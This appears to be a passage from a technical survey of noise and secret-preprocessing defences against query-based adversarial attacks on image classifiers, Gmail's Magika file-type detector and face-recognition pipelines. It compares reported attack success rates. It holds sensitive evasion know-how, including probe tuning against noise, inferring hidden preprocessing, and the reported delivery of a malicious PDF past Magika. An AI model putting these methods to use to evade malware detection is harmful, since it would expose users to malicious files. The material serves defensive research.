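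Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved an upper limit on the number of queries for more general scores, which also depends on the ratio of noise to probe size. The limit grows with $(\nu/\mu + \sqrt{2}/2)^2$, where $\nu$ is the noise per value and $\mu$ is the probe per value. For the short probe above, the limit is about 78 times as large as without noise, compared with a factor of 62 from the linear calculation.

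Other attacks use random search. They propose a change and keep it if the score falls. For a linear score, noise makes this decision wrong with probability $\arctan(\sqrt{r})/\pi$, which is 46% for the short probe and 21% for the long one. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, derive a similar arctangent and point out that the protection therefore levels off as the noise grows. (They are a different team from the Nguyen and colleagues who studied noise training.)

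### How much small noise protects

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, make the strongest claims for this defence. They added noise to the inputs of a standard ImageNet network and attacked 250 photographs it had labelled correctly, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 and up to 20,000 queries per image. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

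| Attack | Output it uses | No noise | $\sigma = 0.001$ | $\sigma = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | label | 88.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| HopSkipJump | label | 99.6 | 32.4 | 8.4 |
| GeoDA | label | 72.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| SimBA | scores | 74.4 | 50.4 | 10.0 |
| SimBA-DCT | scores | 95.2 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Bandit-TD | scores | 98.4 | 8.4 | 16.4 |

Noise of 0.01 reduced the average attack success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.47%. On CIFAR-10, the same noise reduced HopSkipJump's success rate after 10,000 queries from 89.2% to 22.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.34% to 90.57%.

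These attackers mostly used the default settings of published attacks, so they did not lengthen their probes to overcome the noise. Bandit-TD succeeded twice as often with the stronger noise as with the weaker, probably because the attack had stopped working in both cases and the stronger noise caused more errors by itself.

Qin and colleagues say that an early version of this work overestimated how well small noise defends a model because it did not consider larger probes. When they set both the probe and the noise to 0.01 per value, the NES attack, which estimates gradients from random directions, almost never failed on CIFAR-10. An attacker can't enlarge the probe indefinitely, because a real network's score is not linear. On ImageNet, raising the probe from 0.01 to 0.05 per value increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. A defender therefore needs noise larger than the largest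 probe that still works.

The next table shows their results against attackers who tuned the probe size and the number of repeats. The attackers had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, about 13/255, and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each attack column gives the success rate in per cent. Bandit is a gradient-estimation attack that reuses information from earlier steps, and Square Attack is a random search.

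| Dataset and defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.60 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, noise 0.02 | 93.60 | 95.0 | 52.2 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10, noise 0.05 and noise training | 92.40 | 48.4 | 15.9 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 89.48 | 19.3 | 37.7 | 50.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training and noise 0.05 | 87.40 | 15.8 | 10.9 | 27.0 |
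| ImageNet, none | 74.90 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| ImageNet, noise 0.02 | 73.00 | 75.5 | 46.4 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet, noise 0.05 and noise training | 71.15 | 57.9 | 39.7 | 85.4 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 61.60 | 27.6 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training and noise 0.05 | 58.15 | 13.6 | 19.0 | 61.4 |

Noise alone appears to be a much less effective defence here than in Byun and colleagues' tests, even though the noise is twice as strong. Square Attack still succeeds on almost nine images in ten. The budgets and networks differ between the two sets of tests, so the attackers' tuning may not explain the whole gap.

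Training a network with noise lets it tolerate stronger noise at test time. Against NES on CIFAR-10, much of the benefit comes from the training itself, since the attack failed on 40.7% of images even when no noise was added at test time. Square Attack failed on only 6.1% of images against the same network without noise, so test-time noise matters more against that attack.

Combining the defence with adversarial training gives the best result in the table. Compared with adversarial training alone, it lowers the success rate of Square Attack by about 23 points on both datasets and reduces clean accuracy by two to three and a half points. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect when they added noise to the hidden layers. After 1,000 Square Attack queries on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with noise and 77.8% with both.

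### When repeated queries help

Averaging the outputs of repeated queries helps some attacks and hurts others, even when the total number of queries stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues tested input noise in front of VGG19, an image network, on CIFAR-10. The noise lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. After 10,000 queries of Square Attack, averaging ten outputs for each input reduced robust accuracy from 27.1% to 3.2%. Under NES, averaging raised it from 58.0% to 78.8%.

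Qin and colleagues' experiments show the same contrast. With ten repeats and a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.1% to 12.1%, while that of NES on ImageNet rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%.

NES probably gains little from repeating queries because it adds up many slopes, which already averages out most of the noise, and repeats reduce the number of directions it can try. Square Attack decides after each comparison whether to keep a change, so a more reliable comparison can be worth ten queries.

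In the NES test on CIFAR-10, the attacker used a probe of 0.001 per value against noise of 0.02 and failed on 48.4% of images. Ten repeats, with ten times as many queries allowed, reduced the failure rate only to 34.2%. In the linear calculation, a probe ten times as long reduces $r$ as much as 100 repeats would. Indeed, the tuned NES attack in the table failed on only 5% of images at the same noise level, though it may have been run on a different network.

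Byun and colleagues argue that averaging has limited value to the attacker because it uses too many queries. Their results support this only for small query limits. They ran HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, repeating each query and taking the most frequent label. Five repeats lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2% with 10,000 queries, but twenty repeats raised it from 31.0% to 46.6% with 200,000 queries.

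They also argue that averaging gives the wrong answer because networks are not linear. Their example is the score $x^T x$, whose average over noisy copies is too high by $d\sigma^2$. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and noise of $\sigma = 0.01$, the error is about 15. But this error is the same at every point, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one output from another. Even where the error varies, the averaged score is the right one to attack, because the attacker wants to fool the noisy system.

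The defence depends on returning a single noisy answer to each query. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, which averages out noise that the attacker would otherwise have to average out through repeated queries. For this reason, Qin and colleagues argue against using smoothing to stop query attacks. Returning scores averaged over 100 copies reduces $r$ by a factor of 100.

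Noise may also help indirectly by forcing the attacker to send more queries. Byun and colleagues note that thousands of nearly identical images can alert an operator. But an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, and the operator then has to store and compare a long history.

### Attackers who see only labels

An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from a small change to the input unless the label changes, so many such attacks work at the decision boundary. To find it, they start from a misclassified image and run a binary search along the line between that image and the original.

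Byun and colleagues found that noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ changed the label of about 25% of the images submitted by attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 2.1% of clean images. When an attacker searches for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, a single wrong answer can make them discard the half that contains the boundary, and an ordinary halving search never returns to it. This explains why noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ was enough to stop Sign-OPT and GeoDA almost completely, while SimBA-DCT, which uses the model's scores, still succeeded on 68.4% of images.

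Noise doesn't always weaken label-only attacks more than score-based ones, though. Nguyen and colleagues report that RayS did more damage than the score-based attacks even with noise in place. RayS searches a discrete set of directions instead of estimating a slope from tiny differences, which may make it less sensitive to small errors. Input noise worked well against SignFlip, another label-only attack, raising VGG19's accuracy under attack from 6.4% to 86.0% while lowering its clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

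With enough queries, noise can give a label-only attacker information that a deterministic system would not reveal. A deterministic system returns the same label at every point on one side of the boundary, but when noise is added, the share of wrong labels varies smoothly with the image's distance from the boundary. If the boundary is flat and 31% of the answers are wrong, the image lies half a standard deviation of the noise away from it. The attacker can use this share as a score, but needs about 2,100 repeated queries to measure it to within one percentage point.

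Attackers can also avoid most of the measurement of the target by taking gradients from a model of their own. Byun and colleagues tested Subspace Attack, which queries the target but uses two substitute networks to help choose its directions. With noise of 0.01, the attack succeeded on 61.2% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 100% without noise. When they added the noise to an adversarially trained network, the rate fell to 42.4%, and the network had mislabelled more than half of the images counted as successes before any attack. They don't expect noise to help against perturbations that an attacker builds entirely on another model.

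### Discovering unknown preprocessing

Even if a company keeps its preprocessing secret, an attacker can infer it from the outputs. Suppose an attacker who sees scores submits 256 uniformly grey images, one for each brightness level. If the system rounds every value to eight levels, the images produce at most eight different outputs, and the jumps between them show where the borders are. If the system adds noise, sending the same image several times produces different scores, and their spread indicates how strong the noise is. A codebook computed separately for each image is harder to map because it has no fixed borders.

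The noise studies above used research networks that the experimenters controlled, so they don't show how well secret preprocessing protects a commercial product. Two studies from 2025 examine more realistic pipelines, which don't add noise or cluster feature values but do alter the input in ways the attacker may not know.

### A file-type detector in Gmail

Google uses a neural network called Magika to identify file types. Gmail relies on it, among other checks, to send each attachment to the right malware scanner. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a malicious PDF for another file type can therefore keep it from reaching the scanner that would have recognised it.

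Magika reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of each file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) could attack it directly because Google had published the weights that Gmail used. Changing five bytes was enough to make it misclassify 90% of files. When they changed only bytes that left the file working, they needed to change 13 to reach the same rate across seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the file extension first, because Gmail's other rules would otherwise have sent the file to the PDF scanner.

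They then tested several ways to make the private model differ from the public one. Giving the private model the same design but a different random initialization reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 35% when the attacker could change ten bytes. The attack regained much of its success when the attacker trained several substitute models and attacked them all at once.

Another defence changed which bytes the model read. It shifted each of the three segments by up to a few hundred bytes and varied their lengths, while keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. The attacker did not know the new positions, and perturbations built on a single substitute model transferred much less often than before.

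This protection disappeared once the attacker modelled the selection. Nasr and colleagues trained up to 4,096 substitute models with randomly chosen positions and built perturbations that fooled them together, which raised the success rate above 90%. Another version of the attack needed less computation. The attacker first sent the target probe files with shifted contents, used its responses to narrow down the positions, and could then train substitutes only for the likely ones.

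The attack is EOT with substitute models in place of random draws. It required a lot of resources, which matters to a defender who only needs some other part of the system to be easier to fool than the detector. Google eventually deployed the preprocessing with a secret encryption key. An attacker with substantial resources then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues caution that a long search using queries to the deployed system could still evade it.

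### Face detectors and face recognition

Face-recognition systems use a separate model, the face detector, to crop a photograph to the face before comparing it with known faces. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an attacker knows the recognition model but guesses the wrong detector. The attacker may be someone who alters their own photographs to protect their privacy.

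The pipelines used open-source parts and were tested offline on 3,000 photographs of 300 people, with seven face detectors and three attacks. Nearly every attack succeeded when the attacker and the system used the same detector. With different detectors, the result depended on the pair. An attack called LowKey, built for the MediaPipe detector, succeeded only 22% of the time when the system used OpenCV, 78 points lower than with matching detectors. But when LowKey was built for the MTCNN detector and the system used YOLO, which crops faces similarly, it succeeded 98% of the time. The method of resizing the cropped face made little difference.

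Part of the attack's loss of strength occurs even if the attacker knows the detector. In most of the tests, the system cropped the altered photograph in the same place as the original. When Croft and colleagues ran the detector again on the altered photograph, the perturbation shifted the crop slightly. Under LowKey, the similarity between the original and altered faces rose from −0.58 to −0.30, where 1 means identical features, so the attack was weaker.

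They then averaged the attack over nine versions of the preprocessing at each step, five with different detectors and four with different resizing. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, of attacks originally built for MTCNN when the system used OpenCV.

| Attack | Built for MTCNN only | Averaged over preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 66 | 90 |
| MIM | 69 | 89 |
| TIP-IM | 84 | 90 |

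The averaged attack draws its detectors from the same software library as the target system, so over many steps it probably includes the target's own detector. The experiment therefore covers an attacker who can list the likely detectors but doesn't know which one the system uses. A private detector unlike the public ones would be a harder test.
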